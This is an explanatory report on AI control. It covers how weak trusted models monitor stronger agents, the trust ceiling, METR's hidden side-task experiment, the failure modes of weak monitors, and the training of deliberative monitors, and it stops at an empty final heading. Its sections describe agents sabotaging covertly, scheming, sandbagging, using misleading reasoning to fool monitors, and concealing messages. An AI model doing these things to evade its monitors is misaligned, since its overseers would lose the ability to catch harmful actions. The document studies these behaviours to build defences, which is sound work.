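# Keeping weaker trusted AI models useful as monitors while frontier models advance

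## What makes a model trusted, and why the trusted tier falls behind

AI developers increasingly let models work on their own as agents, which write and run code, edit files, and send messages, sometimes for hours. Nobody can read everything a busy agent does, so developers have a second model, the monitor, read the record of its work and flag whatever looks harmful. Monitoring is one of the main tools of AI control, a branch of safety research on how to use AI systems safely even if they have goals their developers did not intend.

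Another very capable model would be best at checking a very capable agent's work, but it may have the same flaws as the agent. Control researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals and deliberately hides this from its overseers. Some of them have therefore proposed using a monitor too weak to scheme, which they call a trusted model. It checks work done by frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Frontier models keep improving, but a model that is trusted because it is weak cannot simply improve along with them.

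### How a monitor works and how researchers score it

A monitor reads a transcript of the agent's work and returns a number called the suspicion score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a scale of 1 to 10 and averages several answers from the same monitor. *Back to Basics* (2026) instructs its monitor to use a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 means complete uncertainty about whether anything is wrong. To act on these scores, the developer picks a threshold. When a transcript's score reaches it, the system sends the transcript to a human reviewer or blocks the action.

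Two rates describe the monitor. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much alone. A monitor that flags everything, for example, has a perfect true positive rate. Evaluators usually fix the false positive rate at a level the reviewers can handle and compare how many harmful cases each monitor catches at that level. Pramod and colleagues hold it below 10%. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses 5% and sets the threshold separately for each pairing of agent and monitor. One of those thresholds was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the monitor flagged any transcript it rated at least 12% likely to deserve a flag. Such scores are best read as a ranking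 of transcripts, even if the prompt describes them as probabilities.

The false positive rate matters so much because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the actions sent to reviewers are harmful. For half of them to be harmful at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to drop to 0.008%, or one in 12,500 harmless actions.

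In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy, in which people hear "1% false positives" and forget how few real cases there are to find. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his illustration of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate, the same proportions as in the example above. The researchers were looking for malicious commands among ordinary ones and got far more false alarms than they had expected. They decided it was better to employ analysts to sift the alarms than to tighten the detector and miss attacks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in a hundred, and only rare exceptions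 reached one in a thousand.

Adding reviewers helps only if they stay alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were handling permission requests in the middle of other work, so these percentages don't apply to dedicated auditors reviewing a queue of flagged items. Auditors probably also become less likely to catch problems as they review more items, though. A monitor that raises too many false alarms therefore weakens the human review that follows it.

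Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real figures for the trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the coding agent's actions in two stages. The first is a fast filter tuned to err towards blocking. In the second, the model reviews the actions the filter caught more slowly, reasoning in writing. The table applies the error rates to the imaginary 100,000 actions.

| Monitor | False positive rate | True positive rate | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught, of 10 |
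|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% | 80% | about 1,000 | 8 |
| Fast filter alone (Anthropic) | 8.5% | 93.4% | about 8,500 | 9.3 |
| Both stages (Anthropic) | 0.4% | 83% | about 400 | 8.3 |

Each day, the second look removes about 8,100 false alarms but lets one more harmful action through. Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real cases, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the full system's miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The company also tuned the checker to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and it does not present Sonnet 4.6 as a trusted model in the sense used in AI control. The rates show what a working monitor looks like, but they don't measure how well it would catch a scheming model.

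The two rates also don't measure whether a flag comes in time to prevent harm. In an example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 of a transcript and mails out the stolen passwords at message 68. A flag at message 71 counts as a true positive but comes too late to help. The researchers therefore credit a monitor only when its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. All of their monitors did poorly on this stricter measure for one kind of misuse, in which a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, although the best of them had done well on the ordinary measures.

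### The inability argument

The rates above measure a monitor's ability only if it reports what it finds, which a scheming monitor might not do. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that works on AI control, described how a developer might decide which models to rely on. He credited the original point to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt.

Shlegeris imagined a developer who is planning how to train, test and deploy powerful models and wants the plan to be safe even if some of them scheme. He thought it less than 50% likely that scheming would become a notable problem before AI made human workers obsolete, but he considered that likely enough to plan for. To make such a plan, the developer has to sort the models into those that might be scheming and those that are not.

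His first premise is that no reliable test shows a capable model not to be scheming. Good behaviour under examination proves little, because a competent schemer would behave well under examination too. The premise was still standing a year later. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, broke the risk into a product of three probabilities:

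P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(the outcome follows, if it does)

Evidence about alignment is relevant to the middle term, but they judged the science of such evidence too young to be the main basis for a safety argument. One reader of Shlegeris's argument suggested another way to lower the middle term: perhaps some models, such as those trained only to predict text, have no real chance of scheming. Shlegeris accepted that form of argument but was unsure that it worked in this case. Another reader objected that the text comes from people, who often conceal their aims, so a model could learn to do the same by imitating them.

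The second premise is that a capability test can show that a weak model is unable to scheme. This concerns the first term of the product, and if that term is close to zero, the other two hardly matter. Redwood Research writes on its site that the easiest way to rule out scheming is to note that the model is "too dumb to pull that off".

Shlegeris proposed testing models with a multiple-choice quiz. Some questions are about strategy, such as when a model with hostile aims should move against its overseers. Others are about the model's own situation, such as what share of the code it writes a human reads before anyone runs it. The developer first fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on some of the questions and their answers, then scores it on the rest. The fine-tuning is meant to prevent sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, because a model that has learned to answer some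 questions correctly would find it very hard to feign ignorance on others from the same pool. Balesni and colleagues accept this reasoning for short question-and-answer tests but doubt that its conditions hold when a test involves long reasoning or many steps.

The quiz relies on Shlegeris's assumption that a schemer would have to think its strategy through inside a forward pass, a single run of the network that produces one token (a word or part of one) and leaves no readable reasoning. Under this assumption, a model that fails the quiz even after fine-tuning is very unlikely to be scheming, whatever tools or prompts it is given. Having used GPT-4, then the leading model, he suspected that it would do fairly badly. The assumption may not hold for newer models, which reason at length before they answer. Shlegeris added that some threats also require copies of a model to coordinate with one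 another, and that a developer could test for this ability separately.

The division follows from the two premises. Confidence that a model cannot scheme falls as its capability rises, so a developer who sorts models by this test can trust only the weaker ones. Shlegeris saw three resources for a safety plan: smart untrusted models at a fairly low price, trusted models that are dumb and extremely cheap, and human reviewers, who are trustworthy and expensive. Trusted monitoring combines them. Before a command proposed by the untrusted model runs, the trusted model reads it in context and occasionally passes it to a human.

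Asked whether "trusted" was just another word for "aligned", Shlegeris answered that a trusted model is one whose developer is sure it is not working against them. A capable model with entirely good intentions is untrusted if nobody can establish those intentions. The label depends on the developer's evidence, so it can change even when the model does not. Shlegeris also said that there should be no models that are trusted and unaligned, in the sense of trying to defeat the developer's safety measures. Meeting this requirement depends on the tests used to establish trust, and a developer relying on a faulty test can violate this requirement without knowing.

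### The trust ceiling

A developer can trust a model on the grounds that it is unable to scheme only up to some level of capability, called the trust ceiling. To locate that ceiling, the developer must say what scheming requires. Balesni and colleagues give a minimal list. Given a goal and a strong incentive, the model must understand that someone with opposing aims has power over it through oversight. It must then recognize that it should do one of three things, and be able to do it: play along and wait, escape or disable the oversight, or change the other party's aims.

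Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind set numerical thresholds for a similar list in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argue that a misaligned model could do severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness (a working knowledge of what it is and how it is deployed) and enough stealth to evade oversight as well as the top 5% of humans. They base the second requirement on a comparison with employees. Code review, security monitoring and similar checks have historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the firms they work for, so a model under equally strong oversight should need comparable skill. The researchers built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. A model counts as safe on these grounds if it passes fewer than nine of the eleven or fewer than four of the five. They concede that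 the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

None of the models they tried came near either mark; between them, they passed three of the eleven and two of the five. But the newest of these models dated from 2025, and the researchers extend the conclusion only to a tested model and its immediate successors. The frontier of late 2026 is well beyond that. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* found that more capable models schemed more, in tests that often nudged the model towards a goal. This is consistent with frontier models approaching or passing the ceiling, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is.

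Phuong and colleagues ask whether a model could do severe harm despite ordinary oversight, but a model might be able to scheme in small ways long before it could do such harm. Their case also takes the surrounding oversight as given, and a monitor is part of that oversight. A developer choosing a monitor therefore has reason to use the stricter standard that the model cannot scheme at all, which lowers the capability ceiling.

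Wherever it lies, its effect on the trusted tier, the set of trusted models a developer has at a given time, is easy to derive. Write F for the capability of the best frontier model and C for the ceiling, and pretend for the moment that capability is a single number. While F is below C, the frontier model is itself trusted and can monitor its own copies. Once F passes C, the best trusted model stays at C, and the capability gap between agent and monitor is

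gap = max(0, F − C).

C depends on the capability that scheming requires, which doesn't rise when frontier models improve, so every further gain at the frontier widens the gap by the same amount. A developer can keep building new trusted models and make them cheaper, but while it relies on this argument, it cannot make them more capable than C. In practice it will have to stop somewhat short of C, because its tests are imperfect and it must avoid trusting a model that can scheme. Balesni and colleagues expect all inability arguments to become harder to make as models take on more complex tasks and learn to sandbag.

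Two of the simplifications affect what a developer can do about this. First, C is not wholly fixed, since tighter oversight of a model raises the skill it would need to scheme successfully. Second, capability is not a single number. The skills that make a good monitor, such as reading code closely and noticing that a command is unrelated to the assigned task, overlap with the skills of scheming but are not identical to them. Since the ceiling applies to scheming ability, a model would become more useful and stay trusted if a developer could improve its monitoring without improving its ability to scheme. How far this is possible is an important empirical question.

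### What a developer might keep constant

"Keeping a monitor useful" can mean several things, and proposals are easy to misjudge when these meanings are confused. One meaning is preserving the monitor's absolute skill, which requires no work from the developer. If a model with frozen weights catches 80% of the harmful cases in a fixed set of transcripts today, it will catch about 80% of them next year.

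A better candidate is the monitor's skill relative to the agent's, since next year's agent will produce different transcripts from this year's. METR measures relative skill as the agent's time horizon divided by the monitor's. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. If the monitor's horizon stays at one hour while the agent's grows from two hours to sixteen, the ratio rises from 2 to 16. METR found that this ratio predicted fairly well how often its monitors missed something when they could not see the agent's reasoning.

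The developer might also want to preserve the grounds for trusting the monitor. A test result applies to the model as it was when tested. If the developer then trains the model further, gives it longer to reason or has it work with other models, somebody has to ask whether the result still holds. As frontier models improve, the monitor has to improve too just to keep the same relative skill, and those improvements put the grounds for trust in question. A study that reports a better monitor therefore addresses only part of the problem. It may not show whether the improved monitor keeps pace with the next agent, or whether the old reasons for trusting it still apply.

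Researchers have proposed four responses. The first is to train weak models specifically for monitoring, and *Bruce W. Lee's Shortform* describes this sort of investigative work as an underexplored target for training. The second gives an unchanged model more computation and divides the work better, as in *Back to Basics*, where one monitor picks out suspicious excerpts and another scores them. The third strengthens the trusted tier through a chain in which each trusted model helps to vet a somewhat stronger one, which then takes over as overseer. The fourth uses a strong, untrusted model as the monitor and adds separate checks on whether it is honest.

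All of them work around the lack of a test that can show a model is not scheming without relying on its being incapable. Shlegeris noted that if researchers found such a test, the division between smart untrusted models and dumb trusted ones would become obsolete. A frontier model that passed could join the trusted tier, and the ceiling would no longer apply to it.

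## How detection changes with the capability of monitor and agent

The capability gap between agents and trusted monitors matters only if monitors miss more as the gap widens. To test this, METR paired many models as agents and monitors in an experiment published in January 2026. The monitors ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and METR measured how often each monitor missed what each agent did.

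### METR's side-task experiment

METR gave each agent a main task and a side task, and told the monitor only about the main task. The agent had to complete both tasks without alerting the monitor. The monitor read the transcript and the main task's instructions, then estimated the probability that the agent had been working on anything else. The hidden side task is a proxy for sabotage, which an agent would also have to carry out during ordinary work.

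The six main tasks come from the collection of software tasks that METR uses mostly to measure time horizons. The shortest is to look up a vote count from an Austrian election, which takes a person about two minutes. In three others, the agent has to extract a secret from a small language model, and in another it has to identify a molecule. The longest is a machine-learning exercise, which the task table lists at eight hours, although the accompanying text gives the longest time as four hours.

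The nine side tasks are mostly much shorter. They range from counting the odd numbers in a list of seven, which takes a person about ten seconds, to a puzzle that takes about two hours. Some are harmless, such as copying a line of text into a file, while others would worry a security team, such as installing a package with a known severe vulnerability.

METR set its 5% thresholds using innocent runs, in which the agent did only a main task. The main result is a figure called percent uncaught, the share of runs in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor fails to flag it. It is the product of two probabilities:

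percent uncaught = P(agent completes the side task) × P(monitor does not flag the run, if the agent completes it)

An agent can therefore have a low percent uncaught because it is incompetent. Suppose one agent completes 90% of its side tasks and the monitor catches 80% of those runs, while another agent completes only 30% and the monitor catches 40% of those. Percent uncaught is 18% for both, though the monitor's catch rate was twice as high against the first agent. Refusals also lower the figure, and OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused several of the harmful-looking side tasks. METR therefore also reports the monitors' results on completed side tasks alone.

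### What time horizons predict

Monitors with longer time horizons were better at catching any given agent, and agents with longer horizons went uncaught more often. The percentage uncaught therefore rose with the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's when the agent's reasoning was hidden.

METR found only a correlation with this ratio, and there are reasons to doubt that capability alone produced it. If the ratio were all that mattered, an agent with a two-hour time horizon watched by a monitor with a half-hour horizon would go uncaught as often as a sixteen-hour agent watched by a four-hour monitor. A developer would then have to double its monitor's horizon every time the frontier's doubled to keep the share of missed cases constant.

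Older agents such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o do not reason separately before they answer, so the monitor saw everything they wrote, and they often mentioned the side task openly. Newer agents could plan in reasoning that METR withheld from the monitor, which explains some of their apparent advantage. METR acknowledges that this handicapped the older models and may give them a private scratchpad in future tests.

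The agents were also far from expert at the job. Nobody had trained them for it, and METR made little effort to find prompts that would bring out their best performance. Even GPT-5 often behaved in obviously suspicious ways, so the measured catch rates may be too high for agents that are consistently careful. But METR did not tune the monitors either, and better prompts for them would probably have raised the catch rates. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

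The sample is also small. A threshold that flags 5% of 120 innocent runs depends on about six of them. Confidence intervals that include this uncertainty were about 50 percentage points wide in the worst cases. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of side tasks, because METR calculated them by resampling runs. A different set of nine side tasks might have given different curves. METR found no convincing relationship between the length of a task and the difficulty of monitoring it, and attributed this to the limits of its setup.

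### How weak monitors fail

The weakest monitors sometimes failed to notice the side task. In one of METR's examples, the agent downloaded and ran a tool that searches Linux systems for vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo rated the probability of a side task at zero and wrote that the agent had worked only on its assignment. GPT-4o overlooked a combinatorics problem that an agent solved halfway through a machine-learning task. Somewhat stronger monitors made this mistake mainly on longer main tasks, which tend to produce longer transcripts.

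Most monitors could describe what had happened fairly well, including actions unrelated to the main task. Relatively often, they detected such an action but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. GPT-4o, for example, detected an agent running the same vulnerability tool but treated this as possibly part of the assigned attempt to extract a secret.

GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run on the longer and more obvious side tasks. Most of the runs it missed left little evidence in the transcript, such as a short answer written to a file, and METR doubts that any monitor could be expected to catch these. But GPT-5 sometimes excused odd behaviour that the researchers thought a person would have questioned.

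These failures call for different remedies. A developer can tell a monitor more clearly what counts as suspicious, but this won't help with an action that the monitor never noticed. *Back to Basics* gives a sense of how common each failure is against a much stronger agent. Its six monitors, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 doing system administration while also carrying out a covert harmful task. The transcripts came from a collection built to be hard to monitor, with all of the agent's reasoning removed. The researchers sorted 1,200 of the monitors' failures into four types:

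| What the monitor did | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the harmful action | 621 | 52% |
| Noticed only part of it | 34 | 3% |
| Described it but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 23% |
| Recognised the attack but gave too low a score | 272 | 23% |

In 45% of the failures, the monitor found the evidence but misjudged it. The share of failures in which it missed the evidence entirely is larger than METR's description of its own monitors suggests, probably because these transcripts were much harder.

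A weak monitor can also misread evidence that is stated in words. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. Monitors read the beginning of the agent's reasoning and predicted whether the agent would obey the planted instruction. The researchers compared each monitor's performance with the best performance possible from the same reasoning. Two weak monitors, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, fell significantly short of this ceiling in all 15 comparisons, while three strong monitors did so in only 3 of 18.

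On the banking tasks in that study, the weak monitors performed near chance after 30% of the reasoning (0.50 and 0.53, against a ceiling of 0.78). After 50%, both gave low scores to 9 of the 33 cases in which the agent's compliance was already settled. The strong monitors' early misses were often unavoidable. After 30% of the reasoning, both gave low scores to 15 settled cases across two sets of tasks, and in 9 of these the agent had not yet mentioned the injection.

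### What monitors gain from the agent's reasoning

METR also tested what happens when monitors can read the agent's reasoning. With GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting as the agent, the average catch rate rose from 52% to 80%, so monitors missed 20% of the completed side tasks instead of 48%. The figures have changed twice since publication:

| Version | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible | Difference |
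|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 92% | 53 points |
| Corrected 27 January 2026 | 30% | 88% | 58 points |
| Corrected 23 July 2026 | 52% | 80% | 28 points |

The summary at the top of METR's post still gives the increase as "over 50 percentage points". This fits both earlier versions, so METR probably didn't update it. The summary is now wrong because the current increase is 28 percentage points, although that happens to be a relative rise of just over 50% from the current starting figure.

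Even the 28-point gain may not come entirely from seeing the reasoning. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor the transcripts that included GPT-5's reasoning. It also had to run the agents with visible reasoning on a subset of the main tasks. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller, from 72% to 78%, but monitors saw only summaries of that model's reasoning and already caught it more often without them. METR warns against comparing the two agents directly, because the results cover different sets of runs.

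Visible reasoning also makes transcripts longer, which caused a problem for the weakest monitors. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read 23% of the runs because they were too long for it to process at once, and METR gave each of these a suspicion score of zero. The figure was 8.7% for DeepSeek R1 and below 4% for every other monitor. Most of the overlong transcripts came from agents with visible reasoning. Weak monitors therefore seem to have worse judgement on these transcripts than they do, which is one reason the horizon ratio is harder to interpret when reasoning is visible. A developer could fix part of the problem by splitting transcripts into pieces.

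Showing a weak monitor the agent's reasoning can improve or worsen detection, depending on the type of sabotage. Arnav, Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues tested this on single-step coding problems in *Unfaithful reasoning can fool chain of thought monitoring*. For subtle sabotage, such as code that runs more slowly than it should, adding the reasoning raised the monitor's catch rate two- to sevenfold. For blatant sabotage, such as deleting files, it sometimes lowered the catch rate, by as much as 39 percentage points. The harmful code was visible to the monitor, but misleading reasoning led it to classify the code as harmless.

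Kostolansky, a member of the team, writes in *learning and loving*, a page collecting his forum comments, that the monitor was GPT-4.1 mini. That model is weaker than the agents it watched, which included Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1. It caught less than 20% of the subtle sabotage when it saw only the code, and less than 40% when it also saw the reasoning. He adds that human code reviewers would also find these cases very difficult.

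### Relative gap or absolute threshold

The monitor's credulity may come from a difficulty weak models have in suspecting lies, rather than from the gap between GPT-4.1 mini and the agents. A researcher who works on debate suggested this in a comment under the post by Arnav and colleagues. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, often a weaker model, decides between them. The commenter's team had found it very hard to get a weak judge to take seriously the possibility that a debater was lying, at least by prompting alone. The problem mostly went away with a more capable judge.

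The commenter suspected that a good monitor needs some baseline level of capability, including the ability to consider that what it reads might be false. Models well behind the frontier often fall short of this level. If so, whether the monitor reaches that level matters more than how far it trails the agent. The commenter was tentative about this, proposed rerunning the experiment with a frontier model as the monitor, and noted that the team had hardly tried training its weak judges.

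The two views make different predictions:

| Comparison | If the relative gap decides | If an absolute threshold decides |
|---|---|---|
| The same monitor, ever stronger agents | Misses keep rising | Misses stay about the same |
| The same agent, ever stronger monitors | Misses fall steadily | Misses drop sharply at the threshold, then level off |
| Agent and monitor improve together | Misses stay about the same | Misses fall once the monitor passes the threshold |

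The first row matters most to a developer with a fixed trusted monitor. On the relative view, the monitor becomes less useful with every new generation of agents, whereas on the threshold view, a monitor that is good enough today will remain good enough. But the threshold helps only if it lies below the trust ceiling. If a model has to be capable of scheming before it can seriously suspect that another model is lying, no trusted model will pass the threshold.

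METR's correlation with the horizon ratio is consistent with the relative view, but a threshold in monitor ability could also produce it. Suppose that monitors with horizons above one hour miss 10% of side tasks and those below it miss 70%, regardless of the agent's ability. Against agents with horizons of one and four hours, a fifteen-minute monitor has agent-to-monitor ratios of 4 and 16 and misses 70% both times, while a four-hour monitor has ratios of 0.25 and 1 and misses 10% both times. Misses are more common at high ratios even though the ratio itself has no effect.

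METR's finding that agents with longer time horizons go uncaught more often is better evidence for the relative view, since there would be no such trend if detection depended only on whether the monitor passed a capability threshold. This evidence is weakened because newer agents' reasoning is private and they succeed more often at side tasks, but it still favours the relative view. The third row of the table would provide the cleanest test. METR plots pairs of monitors and agents whose horizons are within 10% of each other, but draws no conclusion from them.

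Comparisons between debate judges give the threshold view some support. Dan Valentine, replying to comments on a debate study he worked on, agreed that GPT-4-class models seemed to be the minimum for a reasonable judge. Debate helped GPT-4 Turbo a lot and Claude 2.1 slightly, but had no clear benefit for GPT-3.5. His team tried several times to use judges weaker than GPT-4, without success. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also found that results depend on capability. With less capable models, a long one-sided case for an answer produced false agreement far more often than a debate or a single opening argument did. Judging a debate differs from reading an agent's transcript, but both require a model to doubt what it is told.

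Training may lower the threshold. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability*, researchers trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini as judges on difficult exam-style questions. With a debate to read, both were about 6 percentage points more accurate than judges trained on the same questions without one. GPT-3.5 had shown no clear benefit in Valentine's study. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, a prompt that made the DeepSeek monitor first predict the agent's next action cut its shortfall on banking tasks by more than half. *Monitoring Monitorability* also reports that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when the monitor reasons for longer, which the horizon ratio does not capture. The threshold, if there is one, therefore depends partly on how a developer prepares and uses the model.

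The threshold also depends on how hard the agent's behaviour is to spot. *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control* describes a hard test set on which Claude Opus 4.5 caught 71% of attacks, GPT-5 caught 11% and GPT-5-nano caught none. A threshold would produce a drop this steep, but GPT-5 would be below it, even though it caught nearly all of the obvious side tasks in METR's experiment. If trusted models have to be weaker than GPT-5, none of them would be above the threshold for these attacks.

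This suggests how both views could be right. A monitor may need a minimum level of skill to detect any given kind of harmful behaviour, and stronger agents may be capable of kinds that require more. The skill required would then rise as agents improve, so a fixed monitor would do well for a while before falling behind. On this account, today's weakest monitors fail because they lack basic skill, and better ones will fail later because agents will behave in ways that are harder to detect. The available data fit this account but do not establish it, because no experiment here varies the agent's ability while holding the difficulty of detection constant.

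*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises two concerns about monitoring. If a gap suddenly opens between an agent's skill at producing work and a trusted model's skill at checking it, the monitor might no longer be able to judge the work. A sufficiently capable agent might also conceal messages so well that nobody could detect them from its output. The second problem depends on the agent's absolute capability, and a monitor that only reads transcripts could not overcome it, however skilled it was.

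### Extending the curves to newer models

The comparison is becoming harder to repeat at the frontier because the ratio depends on time horizons that are difficult to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes even the organisation's expanded set of time-horizon tasks as nearly saturated. The best models complete so many of the tasks that the set can no longer measure how much further their abilities extend. If METR can say only that an agent's horizon exceeds some number of hours, the ratio of that horizon to the monitor's is also only a minimum. A developer could then see that a fixed trusted monitor was falling behind, but not how many more misses to expect.

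According to the same report, METR then improved the monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance in its own evaluations, and began exploratory work on whether models can reason about how to tamper with evaluations. The side-task experiment is less suited to studying deliberate underperformance, since a model that underperforms on purpose may take no visible action that a monitor could catch. METR therefore wants separate tests of how much a model can work out without showing its reasoning. It also wants a larger and more varied set of tasks for the original experiment.

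## The case for training weak models to monitor

A trusted model has to stay weak in general, but a developer can still try to make it good at one thing. Monitoring is a promising candidate because it is a narrow task in which the model reads a record and gives a score. Developers train general-purpose models mostly to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks, and a model with little practice at spotting sabotage in another model's transcript probably does it worse than it could with training.

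Nearly half of the weak monitors' errors in *Back to Basics* were errors of judgement, which supports training them to monitor. When the researchers added automatically generated hints to the transcripts, the monitors overlooked far fewer attacks, and almost all the remaining failures were errors of judgement. The researchers therefore recommend training monitors specifically to give the right score once the evidence is in front of them, rather than training them broadly, but they haven't tried this.

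In *SHADE-Arena*, a set of 17 simulated workplaces for testing sabotage and monitoring, Kutasov, Sun and colleagues also found that a better prompt could significantly improve GPT-4o's monitoring even when it conveyed nothing substantially new. A model that improves when its instructions are reworded must already have had some of the skill. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written monitoring responses to 70 transcripts, it improved noticeably on tasks it had not seen.

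### Bringing out ability and adding it

Fine-tuning can improve a monitor in two ways. It can bring out ability that the model already has but does not use under an ordinary prompt, or it can add ability that no prompt would have produced. Write S(default) for the monitor's score with an ordinary prompt, S(best) for its score with the best possible prompt, and S(trained) for its score after fine-tuning. Then

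S(trained) − S(default) = [S(best) − S(default)] + [S(trained) − S(best)].

The first bracket is the ability training brings out, and the second is the ability it adds. Researchers can't try every prompt, so they estimate S(best) from the ones they did try. The estimate is usually too low, which makes some of the ability training brings out look like ability it adds.

Training that only brings out a monitor's existing ability can't raise its performance above S(best). Suppose a monitor catches 40% of harmful cases by default and 60% with the best possible prompt, and each new generation of agents lowers both figures by 10 percentage points. This training raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% once. Two generations later, the rate is back at 40%, and repeating the training doesn't help. Training that adds ability doesn't have this limit, but it may weaken the reasons for trusting the monitor.

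Kutasov and colleagues may have reached the limit when they gave GPT-4o-mini the same training as GPT-4o and saw no improvement. They suspect the smaller model was not capable enough to learn from such complex transcripts. But the training used only 70 examples, and other small models have improved with more data.

### How researchers train a deliberative monitor

In 2026, researchers developed a fuller training method for what they call deliberative monitors. They adapted it from deliberative alignment, which trains an agent to reason about a written safety policy before it acts. A deliberative monitor learns to reason about a written description of scheming before it scores another model's work.

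The researchers start with labelled records of what agents did, such as tool calls, shell commands, file edits and final reports. They remove the agents' private reasoning because future developers may be unable to access it or rely on it. The full training set has 8,688 records from five sources. Two of these, STRIDE and Gloom, are synthetic collections that Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues created for their own monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026). In STRIDE, one model writes a whole transcript in a single response, then revises it after another model judges how realistic it is. In Gloom, one model acts as an agent with a misaligned goal while another simulates the output of its tools. The other three sources contain sabotage of code and computer systems.

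The written specification has a scale for scheming that starts at ordinary work and rises through suspicious but probably innocent behaviour, unauthorised actions with little concealment, and concealed sabotage. The highest level is egregious scheming, in which the agent pursues an unauthorised objective and actively deceives its overseers about it.

A strong teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the specification and each record and writes several candidate rationales, each with a score. Each rationale lists specific observations, gives the best innocent explanation and the best explanation on which the agent is misaligned, and then weighs the two. This format forces the monitor to consider both explanations before choosing one, which matters because accepting an innocent explanation too readily is a common failure. If a candidate's score contradicts the label, the teacher tries again with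 guidance based on the correct label.

A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rates the candidate rationales on whether they cite real evidence, treat both explanations seriously, follow the scoring scale and are consistent. The researchers keep the highest-rated rationale for each record, or drop the record if that rationale falls below a quality threshold.

The weak model then learns to reproduce the surviving rationales and scores through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples. It is given the record and a short prompt but never the full specification, so it has to learn the specification from the examples. In use, it therefore needs only the short prompt, so each check takes little compute.

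An optional last step used reinforcement learning. The monitor wrote its own rationales and scores, and the researchers rewarded it for readable scores that matched the labels and ranked harmful records above harmless ones. They stopped when the gains shrank and the monitor began to overfit, learning quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new cases.

### What the training achieved

The researchers applied the supervised step to nine open-weight models, from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B to the very large Kimi K2.6. They tested the trained models on six collections outside the training data, covering sabotage of machine-learning research, cloud configuration, office work, personal-assistant tasks and desktop computer use.

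Their main measure is a partial area under the curve, which is in effect the monitor's average true positive rate over all thresholds with a false positive rate between 0 and 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.1. A 20% false positive rate is high for practical use. For the company with 100,000 actions a day in the earlier example, it would mean about 20,000 false alarms a day. A monitor can therefore improve on this measure without improving much at the thresholds that company could use.

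Of the two training stages, supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and reinforcement learning added a little. Training also moved Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly weak model, up the ranking. It was the best of the trained models in the main comparison, and it was better on average than three small commercial models with ordinary prompts (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5). It was also cheaper to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were still better monitors but cost much more.

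Qwen3.5-27B also did better than its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is possible because the training labels contain information that the teacher doesn't have when monitoring. When the teacher misjudged a record, the researchers corrected it, and the student learned from the corrected version. A trained monitor can therefore surpass its teacher with reliable labels.

After training, the larger model in each family still did better than the smaller one, and Kimi K2.6 did best overall. Smaller models gained more from additional data than larger ones in the same family, so good data can partly make up for size. This can help a developer restricted to models below the trust ceiling, but the larger models that benefit from the same training may be the ones it cannot trust.

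### Training compared with a better prompt

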